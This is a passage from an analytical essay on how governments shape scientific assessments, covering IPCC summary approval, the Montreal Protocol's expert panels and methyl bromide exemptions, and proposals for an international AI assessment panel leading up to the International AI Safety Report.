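Several of the delegates in the contact group, perhaps most, had introduced themselves as negotiators under the climate convention, and the text assessed research on the agreements they were negotiating. Stavins called this an "irreconcilable conflict of interest" but did not blame any country or individual. One or two countries could remove a sentence because the rules require consensus. In a later post, Resources' *Understanding the IPCC*, he added that governments had cut the passages because they clashed with national positions, and had not questioned their scientific validity.

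The co-chairs replied in a letter, IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014), that the summary was scientifically credible, that the authors had agreed to the approved text, and that the deletions had not affected the chapters or the technical summary. Stavins had also stressed that the chapters were intact, so the disagreement was only about the summary. The authors' consent is weak evidence in the summary's favour, because they gave it after midnight, when the alternative was probably to lose the section. But the co-chairs were right that nobody had made the authors sign a false statement.

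### Interlaken, March 2023

The sixth assessment's synthesis report went to governments in Interlaken, Switzerland, in March 2023. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, which draws on the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's account of the meeting, concluded that large emitters and fossil-fuel producers had weakened the summary. Finland wanted the text to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia blocked this. India, Bolivia and China wanted a reference to transferring technology from rich to poor countries, but the United States kept it out. Germany wanted to play down carbon capture and storage and point out its limits. Saudi Arabia replied that any added context should include the benefits, and the limits ended up in a footnote.

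These examples support a narrower claim than EcoWatch's. The Finnish, Indian and Bolivian proposals would have added text, so their failure does not show that delegates diluted what the scientists had written. China opposed a footnote on how far emissions must fall by 2035 to keep a 50 per cent chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, but accepted the same figures in a table. Saudi Arabia also asked delegates to delete "adverse" from a phrase about observed impacts. Denmark and Chile answered that governments had already approved the word, and it stayed, according to Quartz's *The world's top climate negotiators can't end a meeting*.

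The more serious problem in Interlaken was attendance. The meeting overran, and delegates from poorer countries had to leave. When the Brazilian delegate left on the final Sunday, he pointed out that nobody from South America would remain, and the African delegates had already gone. Those still present informally agreed to change the text only where absolutely necessary, out of fairness to the absent. The IPCC's chair conceded that the mix of people in the room did not meet the panel's rules.

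Governments have very unequal influence even when a session ends on time. In Hughes's data, 104 of the 177 countries that attended at least one approval of a synthesis report typically sent a single delegate, who cannot sit in two contact groups at once. In the working-group sessions of the sixth assessment, the European Union and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59 per cent of the recorded interventions. Persistence matters more than delegation size, since India's small delegations spoke far more often than Japan's large ones.

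### Counting the changes

Many of the published accounts of approval come from participants who lost an argument. Mach and colleagues instead tried to measure the process by comparing the drafts sent to governments for written comment with the versions governments approved, for all eight summaries from the fourth and fifth assessments. Every summary got longer, by between 17 and 53 per cent.

The team also found that deleted words came to more than 30 per cent of added words in only two cases, the 2007 summary on impacts and the Berlin summary on cutting emissions. Even the Berlin summary ended up 27 per cent longer than its draft, so total length is a poor guide to what was deleted.

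Controversy often made a passage longer. In 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed references to cumulative emissions, the basis of the "carbon budget", which estimates how much carbon dioxide the world can emit before it passes a given temperature. According to *Changing climate change*, delegates left this part of the physical-science summary until last. It still grew from 145 words to 275. A box on the convention's aim of preventing dangerous climate change grew by a third in the summary on impacts, but delegates deleted a similar box from the synthesis summary, so the subject alone does not predict the outcome. Governments tend to add explanation when they can reach a compromise and to cut text when they cannot.

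The researchers classified by purpose all 886 changes to the fifth assessment's summary on impacts. Authors made 598 of them before the approval session, in response to governments' written comments. Clarity, scientific rigour and explanation accounted for half of the purposes of these changes. Policy relevance, wider coverage and shifts of emphasis or balance made up a larger share of the purposes for the 288 changes made during the session.

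This is the best available evidence that approval is mostly editing, but it has limits. The team chose this summary because they knew it best, and one of them, Chris Field, had co-chaired the working group that produced it, so they were classifying the motives behind their own side's work. A similar study of the Berlin summary would have been a harder test. Their method also starts from a finished draft, so it cannot detect caution that shaped the draft itself. According to *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, whose authors include a lead author of the fifth assessment's health chapter, repeated review may lead IPCC authors to avoid clear statements.

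Added words can weaken a summary too. The sixth assessment's summary on cutting emissions grew from 31 pages to 53 during approval, and Hughes suspects that some governments wanted to make it harder to use. Saudi Arabia asked seven times in that session to insert "unabated" in sentences about reducing emissions, which would allow for burning fossil fuels with carbon capture. Such an insertion would count as growth in Mach and colleagues' word counts.

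### Joint ownership

Defenders of approval accept some of this damage in return for what Mach and colleagues call "joint ownership" of the findings. They argue that a government that has agreed to a sentence cannot easily dispute it in the climate talks. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had "full ownership" of the fourth assessment because they had approved it. In Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, Field called the process "a little jewel" because it lets scientists test their explanations on the people who will use them.

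The dispute over "adverse" in Interlaken supports the argument on a small scale, because earlier approval protected a word that one government wanted to remove. Campaigners have also benefited from the summaries' official status when using them as evidence in climate lawsuits. Defenders of the AI assessments cannot make this argument, because governments do not approve those texts.

But governments do not always feel bound by what they approve. When they approved the summary of the 1.5°C report in 2018, the United States stated for the record that approval "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement" of all its findings. Two months later, in Katowice, it refused to welcome the report. The sense of ownership that comes from approving a summary may also not spread beyond the delegation. Britain has been among the most active governments in approval sessions, yet researchers know surprisingly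 little about how well parliamentarians understand the summaries' main messages, according to *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency*.

Approval makes it more awkward for a government to deny a finding but does not oblige it to act. This is most useful for the physical science, where a denial could stall the climate talks and authors have usually kept their main conclusions. Approval helps least on the question of who should cut emissions, because governments delete the text they cannot agree on and so are not committed to it.

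Some researchers have proposed moving the most contested political questions into separate assessments, independent of both the IPCC and governments. Stavins suggested, more modestly, that if the IPCC kept reviewing research on international cooperation, it should stop asking country representatives to approve the text unanimously. That would have kept his section intact, but it would also have made it easier for governments to dismiss the section as the opinion of a few academics, and they had more reason to do so on this subject than on any other.

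## Ozone: expert panels inside the Montreal Protocol

Governments work much more closely with their assessors on ozone than on climate. The members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, appoint the experts, question them and use the answers to tighten the treaty. But they do not edit the reports, so they have less say over the wording than with an IPCC summary.

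Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that would otherwise cause more skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Molina and Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy this ozone, and industry disputed the claim for a decade. The first version of the Protocol was modest. It required industrialised countries to halve their CFC production by 2000 and freeze production of halons, gases used in some fire extinguishers. The sociologist Brian Gareau, in a critical 2010 review of the treaty's history, attributes these terms largely to bargaining over trade and market share. Delegates had agreed not to consider the hole in the ozone layer that scientists had just found over Antarctica. *Ozone and climate governance* (2018) also questions the common belief that science drove the policy. The expert panels did not yet exist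 in 1987, so they could only have influenced later changes to the controls.

### Article 6 and the three panels

UNEP's *Article 6* requires the parties (the member governments) to review the treaty's controls at least every four years, beginning in 1990, using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each review, the parties must convene expert panels and decide who sits on them and what they examine. The panels then have a year to report. The treaty therefore sets the timing of assessments in advance, whereas the IPCC's members must agree a new timetable each time.

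The Protocol now has three assessment panels. The Scientific Assessment Panel studies how and why the ozone layer is changing. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies how those changes affect people and nature. In 1991 it reported that phytoplankton, the tiny plants that feed much of the sea, had declined near the Antarctic ozone hole. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel evaluates substitutes for the controlled chemicals.

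The technology panel has the most contact with negotiators. It has about 20 members, supported by committees of about 20 specialists each. Under UNEP's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, governments nominate the panel's members and the Meeting of the Parties appoints them for up to four years, aiming for about half from developing countries. The parties can send the panel questions between the regular reviews. In 2022 they asked it to study how much money the Protocol's Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries pay for the switch to substitutes, would need for 2024 to 2026. IISD, the institute that publishes the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, described this as groundwork for the negotiations on the Fund.

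The terms of reference allow the panel to make technical recommendations when the parties ask for them, but it "does not recommend policy". Members serve as individual experts, take no instructions from governments or companies, and cannot be current representatives of a party. They work without observers and do not share drafts with outsiders. They must reach consensus and record minority views. The parties receive the specialist committees' final reports unchanged apart from agreed corrections, along with any comments from the panel.

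A government that dislikes a report therefore cannot delete paragraphs from it, the way governments did in Berlin in 2014. It has to argue against the report in front of the other parties. More quietly, it can decline to renominate a panel member from its own country, who needs a new nomination to serve another term.

### From a finding to an earlier deadline

The parties can bring a phase-out date forward through a procedure called adjustment. *Landmark Agreement To Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation* explains that an adjustment needs no ratification and takes effect within six months. According to Gareau, the original rule let two-thirds of the parties adopt one if they accounted for half of the world's CFC consumption. Unlike in the IPCC, a few objectors could not block the decision.

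The parties soon went far beyond the 1987 targets, and industrialised countries ended CFC production, with a few exemptions, in 1996. On halons, they also went further than some of their experts had thought possible. The halon committee at first favoured a 60 per cent cut. It could not agree on a full phase-out because the substitutes were imperfect. Industrialised countries nevertheless stopped making halons by 1993, since large stocks already existed and users had been wasting most of the gas.

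Methyl bromide gives a clearer view of how a finding travels. Farmers use this gas to sterilise soil before they plant strawberries and tomatoes. In 1991 the United States used about 25,000 tonnes, almost 40 per cent of the world total. By the mid-1990s UNEP estimated that ending its use by 2001 would cut the cumulative excess of ozone-destroying chlorine in the atmosphere by 13 per cent, more than any other remaining measure. In 1992 the parties had agreed only to freeze production and consumption. A committee under the technology panel then examined the substitutes, and the parties tightened the schedule twice:

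| Meeting | What the committee had found | What industrialised countries agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna, 1995 | Most members thought a 50 per cent cut feasible by 2001 | Cuts of 25 per cent by 2001 and 50 per cent by 2005 |
| Montreal, 1997 | A 75 per cent cut was possible | Cuts of 25 per cent by 1999, 50 per cent by 2001 and 70 per cent by 2003, and a full phase-out in 2005 |

In 1995, developing countries had accepted only a freeze from 2002. In 1997, they agreed to a 20 per cent cut in 2005 and a full phase-out in 2015.

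The committee's finding showed that faster cuts were feasible, but it was not the only reason for the earlier dates. Industry complained in 1997 that the 75 per cent estimate reflected American political pressure, and the committee replied that industry was defending the status quo instead of developing alternatives. The United States, the largest user, did want an early international deadline because its own rules required a phase-out by 2001, which would have put its growers at a disadvantage against foreign competitors still using the gas.

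### When producers help to write the assessment

The technology panel excluded CFC producers from membership but let them sit on its committees, where their knowledge of the products was useful. Gareau notes that most scholars of the Protocol regard this as a success because the committees solved many practical problems with CFC substitutes.

The same approach went badly with methyl bromide. The committee's 65 members in 1994 included manufacturers who had no plans to sell an alternative. According to Edward Parson, a historian of the Protocol whom Gareau quotes, manufacturers and many users fought for a report concluding that no alternatives existed, members accused one another of bad faith, and manufacturers attacked the report when it came out. Gareau calls the result vague, although the committee stated that less than 10 per cent of 1991 use lacked a viable alternative. Parson adds that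 the leaders of the process met the kind of obstruction they had expected from CFC producers in 1989, which had not occurred once those producers joined.

The technology panel responded by recommending a smaller committee and closer attention to whether members' companies sold alternatives. By 2004 the committee had 39 members. UNEP's *Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee* (2004) lists members from governments, universities, non-governmental organisations and fumigation firms, but none from chemical manufacturers. Anyone who had helped to write an exemption request, or had a financial or professional interest in its outcome, had to leave the discussion of it.

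UNEP's *Decision XXIV/8*, which the parties adopted in 2012, set more detailed rules to avoid "even the appearance" of a conflict of interest. Every year, members must declare their own and their partners' patents, shares, jobs and consultancies, along with any significant advice they give governments on carrying out the Protocol. A strong opinion does not count as a conflict. Members may withhold commercially confidential or security-related information, but then they may not take part in discussions or decisions on that topic. If consultation fails, three-quarters of the panel can bar a colleague from an area of work. Negotiators also have a role, because the body that advises on disputes consists of the officials who chair the parties' meetings.

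UNEP publishes the declarations. In UNEP's *Methyl Bromide TOC Members*, the committee's co-chair, Marta Pizano, discloses that she often works as a consultant for the agencies that implement the Protocol. The rules deal less well with who pays for the experts' time, since disclosure does not remove their dependence on funders. In 2004 members from industrialised countries had to find their own funding, normally from their governments or employers, while the Protocol's trust fund paid only the travel costs of members from developing countries.

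### The strawberry exemptions

A government that wants farmers to keep using methyl bromide after the phase-out date must apply for a "critical use" exemption. Under the procedure UNEP described in 2004, the committee checks each application against criteria the parties have written, including whether a workable substitute exists and whether existing stocks could meet the need. The technology panel then recommends the request, says it is "unable to recommend" it or, if information is missing, says it is "unable to assess" it. Governments discuss the interim results, the experts issue a final report, and the parties decide. The experts advise on individual decisions much more directly than IPCC authors do, though they do not choose the policy.

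Gareau observed the parties' meetings during the first round and describes them in *Dangerous Holes in Global Environmental Governance* (2008). In 2003 the United States asked for almost 2,500 tonnes for strawberry fields, and the committee recommended none of it. At a special meeting in Montreal in March 2004, the president of the California Strawberry Commission told delegates that steep slopes, certain soils and local regulations made a quick switch impossible. The American delegation asked the committee to respond. Its co-chair, Jonathan Banks, endorsed the strawberry request in the meeting, saying an industry could not change in a single season. A European Union delegate protested that European growers had nobody there to plead for more gas, and compared the process to "some kind of auction system".

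The United States received exemptions for almost 10,000 tonnes of methyl bromide in 2005, about half of the world total, and its share had passed 90 per cent by 2009. According to TEAP's *MBTOC Interim CUN Recommendations* (2024), the committee was still assessing requests in May 2024, nineteen years after the phase-out deadline for industrialised countries.

Gareau considers the American case to be protectionism in technical language. He points to growing competition from Chinese strawberries, and to 232 demonstration projects in developing countries that found effective substitutes for all but two of the uses they tested. In 2003 the American delegate warned that refusing the exemptions could "shatter the fragile coalition" supporting the treaty at home, which Gareau interprets as a threat to withdraw. The Americans did face some local difficulties, since California limited emissions of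 the alternative fumigants. Economists disagreed about the cost. One study, partly funded by the Strawberry Commission, supported the exemptions, while another found that growers' final costs would be a fraction of the American application's estimate.

The parties' own criteria were much of the problem. To exempt a use of CFCs, governments had to show that the use was necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society. For methyl bromide, the parties accepted "significant market disruption" as grounds for exemption and let the applicant government decide whether it would occur. Even a fully independent committee would have had little standing to challenge that judgement. The committee also lacked data. Campaigners documented at least 5,700 tonnes of methyl bromide in American stockpiles, but US officials treated the quantities as confidential business information.

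### What made close contact workable

GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* attributes the Protocol's success partly to clear stakes, accessible substitutes and a limited number of parties to the problem. But the substitutes still had to be developed. DuPont and ICI, two of the largest CFC producers, stopped research on alternatives in 1981, and DuPont changed its policy only when it expected regulation. By 1990, three years after industry had called alternatives "far from available", the largest producers were closing CFC plants. Their main replacements, which also damaged ozone but much less, earned up to ten times as much as CFCs. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* adds that some firms were already securing patents on the next chemicals and saw the treaty as a way to speed up their sales. Experts from these firms therefore had little reason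 to deny that substitutes worked.

Methyl bromide allows a rough test of these conditions. It too had only a handful of large producers, in the United States, France and Israel, and the same panel and adjustment rule applied. But the producers had no substitute to sell, and hundreds of growers feared losing business to foreign rivals. The comparison is imperfect because agriculture differs from refrigeration in other ways, including soil and climate, but it suggests that a concentrated industry and a majority vote are not enough when any honest assessment would hurt the industry.

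It also helped that the Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and that the Multilateral Fund paid for much of the transition in poorer countries. According to the International Science Council's summary of their argument, the researchers Sabel and Victor credit the treaty's institutions with encouraging firms and officials to experiment with alternatives where they would use them, under regular monitoring.

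AI most resembles the ozone case in having few producers, though even that is disputed. A commenter on Tom Dlal's page of the Effective Altruism Forum called ozone an exceptionally easy problem and a poor guide to AI. A reply pointed out that only a handful of laboratories build the most advanced models, though it placed them all in one country, which overlooks China. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that AI develops faster than climate policy has to move, involves more diverse actors and affects competition more immediately. It lists scientific consensus, identifiable alternatives and financial help for developing countries as conditions of the Protocol's success, and proposes joint research on AI safety and economic arrangements as possible counterparts. Neither is a product that a company could profitably sell in place of a risky model, as DuPont sold new refrigerants. No worldwide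 treaty limits AI either, so there is no schedule of limits that a panel's findings could be used to tighten.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) names the Scientific Assessment Panel, alongside the IPCC, as a possible model for an international body on AI. But some of the topics it suggests for that body, such as how regulation affects innovation and how to manage dangerous capabilities, are closer to the work of the technology panel, where companies had the most to gain or lose from the findings.

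## Proposals for an IPCC for AI, 2018 to 2025

By 2018 politicians and researchers were calling for an "IPCC for AI". The phrase is ambiguous, because the IPCC includes both scientists who write assessments and governments that commission and approve them. Almost everyone who used the phrase wanted scientists to write assessments, but they disagreed about how much power to give governments.

### The panel that Canada and France announced

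President Emmanuel Macron proposed an international panel on AI in March 2018, when he released France's AI strategy. Shortly before the G7 summit that June, he and the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, called for an "international study group" in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They said the group could become a global point of reference for research and good practice. In December the two governments announced plans for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, modelled on the IPCC. United Nations University's *Why We Need an Intergovernmental Panel for Artificial Intelligence* supported the idea, arguing that AI was as complex and uncertain as climate change and that a panel could supply facts and benchmarks for measuring progress.

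The proposed mandate published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada resembled the IPCC's less than the announcement suggested. The panel would "support and guide the responsible adoption of AI", with human rights, inclusion, diversity, innovation and economic growth as its guiding values. It would write "reports and assessments, at the request of its members", but also look for gaps in the work of bodies such as the G7 and the OECD and help coordinate that work. Companies and civil society groups would take part alongside scientists and governments. Its possible subjects included data privacy and the future of work.

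The IPCC has to stay neutral on policy, whereas the AI panel's mission was based on the assumption that countries should adopt AI. A government that ranked the values listed in the mission differently would have had a reason to distrust the panel's findings. The mandate also left the hardest questions, how to choose experts and how to approve a report, to later talks.

### From panel to partnership

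Canada and France first had to recruit members. In the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019), the French digital minister, Cédric O, said they were trying to bring in other countries, "especially within the G7". According to WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI*, by January 2020 they had renamed the panel the Global Partnership on AI, and the United States was the only G7 country that had not agreed to join. It was one of the 15 founding members when the Partnership launched in June 2020. The official announcement, reproduced in the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, presented the Partnership as the result of the 2018 appeal.

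The Partnership kept few of the features that had resembled the IPCC. Its expert working groups published reports on topics such as responsible AI, and *International Institutions for Advanced AI* counts these reports among the early efforts to build consensus on AI's opportunities and risks. But the Partnership never produced a regular assessment of the whole field that governments could use as a common starting point. American reluctance may have contributed to this, as may the original mandate, which already mixed assessment with coordination.

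The Partnership also had trouble with its organisational structure, its budget and the clarity of its mission, according to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024). In July 2024 ministers meeting in New Delhi announced that it would merge with the OECD's work on AI. OECD (2024) reported that the combined partnership began with 44 countries on six continents. Under the OECD's *Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat* (2024), it would keep the Partnership's name, treat both groups of members equally and admit further countries by consensus. Science|Business (2024) described the merger as partly an attempt to include more developing countries.

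Brookings expected the merger to give the Partnership a more dependable budget and its members more say. The merger probably rescued the Partnership, but also took it further from the IPCC model. The OECD's members had adopted a set of non-binding AI principles in 2019, and the merged partnership exists partly to put them into practice, so its experts work inside an organisation that already has a policy on AI. The partnership's reach is also limited because China, a leading AI developer, was not among the 44 countries.

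### Designs from 2023 and 2024

The launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 revived interest in an international panel, this time with more attention to the risks of the most advanced systems. In July 2023 Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and ten co-authors from universities and AI companies sketched four possible institutions in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. One, a Commission on Frontier AI, would establish a scientific position on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI and on ways to manage them. A separate Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance. This division resembles the one between the IPCC and the climate convention.

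Ho and colleagues left the Commission's relationship with governments fairly open. If it followed the IPCC, member states would nominate its experts. Ideally, its main decision-making bodies would have broad geographic representation, and its working groups would consist mostly of scientists. Governments might approve its key documents line by line if legitimacy was the main concern. The Commission could also adopt the IPCC's rule of informing policy without prescribing it, although its suggested topics included how to manage dangerous capabilities.

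Two weeks before the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, proposed an International Panel on AI Safety in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023). They wanted computer scientists and researchers to lead the panel instead of "political appointees or diplomats", and said that it would work in the same way as the IPCC. Researchers do write the IPCC's chapters, but governments elect its leaders and approve its summaries, and the article gave governments no equivalent role.

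A week later Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023), in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, added a list of design principles. The seven authors included Schmidt and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. Their panel would cover only safety and security, leaving other issues to other forums. It would have experts from around the world, stable funding to protect its independence, and no regulatory or policymaking authority. The authors left its governance structure for further discussion, so they did not settle who would appoint the experts or sign off the reports.

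The panel would make no policy proposals, though it would "keep tabs on both technical and policy solutions", so it could presumably compare them. The two texts are less consistent on research. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted the panel to do no primary research, to avoid conflicts of interest. Under the longer proposal, it would help produce measures of AI progress where none existed and develop benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems. A panel that designed the tests would have an interest in defending them when it assessed the results.

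In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues suggested several complementary reports instead of one. Pouget summarised the paper in the OECD's *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*. The UN would build consensus among governments, a slow process that would allow it to address broad policy questions. Another organisation would rely on academic expertise to assess the extreme risks of powerful AI, publish more often and feed its findings into the UN's work.

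*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of such proposals, adds that Pouget and Dennis wanted policymakers to take part in the UN report, as they do in the IPCC, and wanted it to cover benefits as well as risks so that as many countries as possible would engage with it. Governments would therefore have considerable influence over the UN report and much less over the academic one. Producing both reports avoids choosing between the two approaches, but if the reports disagreed, each government could quote whichever suited it. The UN's advisory body had also called for a scientific panel, and the Global Digital Compact of 2024 and then the resolution of August 2025 took up that recommendation, according to The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025).

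Scholefield and colleagues proposed a treaty that would give assessors much more power. It would require rigorous oversight of any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. A network of national AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. The network would assess individual models rather than the state of research as a whole, but it would decide both how dangerous a model was and what to do about it.

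### The case for insulation

None of these authors sets out the argument for insulating an AI assessment step by step, but together they supply its premises:

1. Research on the risks of advanced AI is thin, and experts disagree about what it shows.
2. Governments and companies stand to gain or lose from particular findings.
3. When everyone has to agree on a text, vague or cautious wording is often the easiest compromise.

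If all of this is true, there is a good reason to stop negotiators from choosing an assessment's authors, wording or conclusions.

Ho and colleagues made the first point by comparing AI with climate science. For a recent IPCC report, 234 scientists from 66 countries drew on 14,000 papers. Research on advanced AI had nothing comparable, and experts disagreed even about whether it could cause human extinction. They warned that if governments nominated the members of an AI panel, there would be no "robust climate science discipline to buffer against political interests". The IPCC's authors could defend the word "unequivocally" in 2021 because a huge body of research supported it, but an AI panel would often have less evidence for its conclusions.

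The field has grown since then, but much of the problem remains. Researchers test models for dangerous capabilities, yet Scholefield and colleagues note that rewording a test question can significantly change the result. A model that answers biology questions correctly may still be unable to help a non-expert make a weapon. The UK's AI safety institute has said that such tests cannot currently certify that a system is safe.

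*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a further difficulty, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts on how to estimate catastrophic risks from AI. No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can check a model of one against past records, as an insurer can with a flood model. Modellers therefore often ask experts to estimate the missing numbers, but few people know both AI and a field such as cyberattacks or biological weapons well enough to do so.

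Thin evidence also creates a problem for the insulated panel, because the more an assessment depends on its authors' judgement, the more the choice of authors matters. *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, written after the Bletchley summit by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, repeats criticism that the IPCC lets governments fill author teams with scientists who share their outlook and that its scientists face pressure to conform. The first complaint overstates governments' control, since they nominate authors but the IPCC's own bureaus select them. The second would apply equally to an insulated panel, because insulation prevents political editing but does not make experts represent the range of opinion in their field.

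Ho and colleagues pointed out that opponents of AI regulation were already appealing to national competitiveness, and wanted a "clear buffer" between the experts and policymakers who acted on their states' political and economic interests. Suleyman and colleagues also wanted analysis free of commercial bias. Excluding negotiators from a report would not stop companies from influencing it. That would take conflict-of-interest rules like those the ozone panels adopted after manufacturers obstructed the work on methyl bromide.

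Some of the people who proposed the safety panel ran AI companies, and Suleyman and Schmidt argued that politicians needed to understand AI "before we charge head first into over-regulating". A sceptic might suspect the proposers of wanting to delay regulation, since some American officials in the 1980s had accepted a climate assessment because it would postpone a treaty. Nothing in the proposal proves this motive, and a government that wanted to regulate AI would also have found a reliable account of its capabilities useful.

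The third premise, that consensus encourages weak wording, appears in the 2026 workshop paper. Jackson and colleagues report that participants saw the appeal of a body like the IPCC, which combines many independently developed models into one overall view, but also recognised its limits. The need for consensus has exposed the IPCC to pressure from governments that prefer conservative estimates of risk, and its reports have tended to understate the pace of climate change. A similar body for AI would face the same pressure, because developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down the risks of their systems.

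It is unclear how much government approval leads the IPCC to understate climate risks. Governments deleted text in Berlin, but some of the understatement may come from scientists' own caution, as over sea-level rise in the fourth assessment. The Competitive Enterprise Institute cites the opposite criticism, that the IPCC exaggerates risks and plays down uncertainty. Government approval would not obviously cause that, since the states that intervene most often, such as Saudi Arabia and India, have usually resisted language that implies faster cuts in emissions.

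### The case for letting governments in

Insulating a scientific assessment from governments can also lead officials to ignore it. Pouget and Dennis observed that shared scientific understanding had been a precondition for progress on problems such as climate change and biodiversity. Governments are less likely to share an understanding they did not help form. In the 1980s, officials paid little attention to the small climate advisory group, which reported to no government.

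Contact with governments can also help assessors ask better questions, because experts who never talk to officials may not learn what kind of evidence would change their minds. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, recommended "thinking backwards" from a result that would unambiguously persuade policymakers and the public to step in, for instance by pausing a model's development. His example was a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a biological weapon. He was writing about tests of AI models, but the same reasoning applies to international panels.

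A second objection concerns fairness. A panel that recruited the best-known researchers would take most of them from a few countries, and other countries might reasonably ask who had decided which risks and benefits mattered. Pouget and Dennis therefore wanted varied contributors who would reflect the priorities and expertise of different states. A panel that covered only extreme risks might hold little interest for a government whose main worry was getting any access to AI.

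Ho and colleagues thought that wider representation might weaken the panel's ability to solve the scientific problems and reach a meaningful consensus. They considered a Commission worthwhile in most circumstances, but doubted that one aiming at broad political representation could build scientific consensus effectively. Jackson and colleagues say the task is to insulate the panel from pressure while keeping the legitimacy of broad participation, and call it at least as much a problem of political design as a technical one.

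The two sides disagree partly about why a government would reject a report. Giving a government a role in the process may win it over if it objects because its own experts and concerns were left out. But if it objects because acting on the findings would be expensive, that role gives it a chance to weaken them. A government can have both reasons, so it is hard to predict what participation will do.

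The kind of role governments get also matters. Most complaints about exclusion concern the choice of authors and questions, and a panel could address them without letting diplomats edit its text. The strongest argument for line-by-line approval is that it gives governments joint ownership of the text, which is a separate issue from those complaints.

### Speed

The IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming took almost three years from request to approval, and AI changes much faster than that. Ho and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the previous year's frontier models were already outdated and widely available, and suggested that governments might need "less institutionalized and politically authoritative" advisory panels instead of a formal Commission.

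Rules for AI may also need frequent evidence. Many of the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. As efficiency improves, developers can build equally capable models with less computation, so these limits go out of date. One proposal would have governments review the limit at least once a year, while the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued for revising such limits as often as "every couple of months". A panel that reported every six or seven years would be of little use for these decisions.

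Participants in the 2026 workshop generally wanted risk estimates to be updated when the evidence changed, not only on a fixed schedule. Possible triggers included the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack or the failure of an important assumption, but participants did not agree on how often to update. A small group of experts could work this way, but it would be much harder for a body that needed nominations, two rounds of comments and a week of negotiation for each report.

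The slowness of the IPCC's procedures is therefore a strong objection to copying them, but a weaker objection to having a panel at all. Faster work also gives outsiders less time to find mistakes, and researchers in poorer countries less time to contribute. Pouget and Dennis's division of labour is one response, since the academic report could appear quickly while the UN worked more slowly towards agreement.

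### Evidence that companies hold

IPCC authors work mostly from published studies, but companies hold much of the important information about advanced AI, including unreleased test results and details of how people misuse their products. Suleyman and Schmidt expected their panel to give companies a trusted body to report to, even before any law required it. Where the panel could not get full access, it would collect whatever was public. The longer proposal added that the panel should protect companies' intellectual property so that they would be comfortable sharing detailed information.

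This might persuade companies to cooperate, but it would weaken one of the IPCC's safeguards, because outside scientists could not check a conclusion that rested on confidential data. The ozone panels had a similar problem when American officials treated stocks of methyl bromide as a commercial secret.

Some participants at the 2026 workshop favoured releasing general findings widely and reserving sensitive details, such as the steps of a possible attack, for trusted technical bodies. They also suggested legal protection for companies that disclose a risk before fixing it, because companies otherwise have good reason to keep quiet. They wanted an independent organisation, neither governmental nor commercial, to handle the information. Their example was NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, set up because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators. NASA is an imperfect example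 because it is a government agency, though it does not regulate airlines.

Some evidence is harder still to obtain because testers need access to a model's inner workings. Researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues want public auditors with security clearance to do this testing when the risks are critical. They also expect that a national safety institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country. An international panel would then depend on the institutes of the few countries that build the most advanced models. The governments of those countries could influence the panel's conclusions by choosing which results to share, even if they never saw a draft.

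## The International AI Safety Report

Two weeks after Suleyman and Schmidt called for an AI panel run by scientists, governments at the Bletchley Park summit agreed to support something close to it. Independent experts write the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), and government nominees comment on drafts but cannot block a sentence. Governments therefore have less influence over its text than over the IPCC's summaries. They also find it easier to decline to back a text they have not approved, as the United States did in 2026.

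### The mandate from Bletchley

In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Rishi Sunak said that the way governments had set up the IPCC had inspired the plan for the report. The government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), which launched the project the same day, was more modest. The countries at the summit, including China and the United States, agreed to support a report on the capabilities and risks of "frontier AI", meaning the most advanced models. The report would summarise existing research rather than present new research, make no policy or regulatory recommendations, and be published before the next summit.

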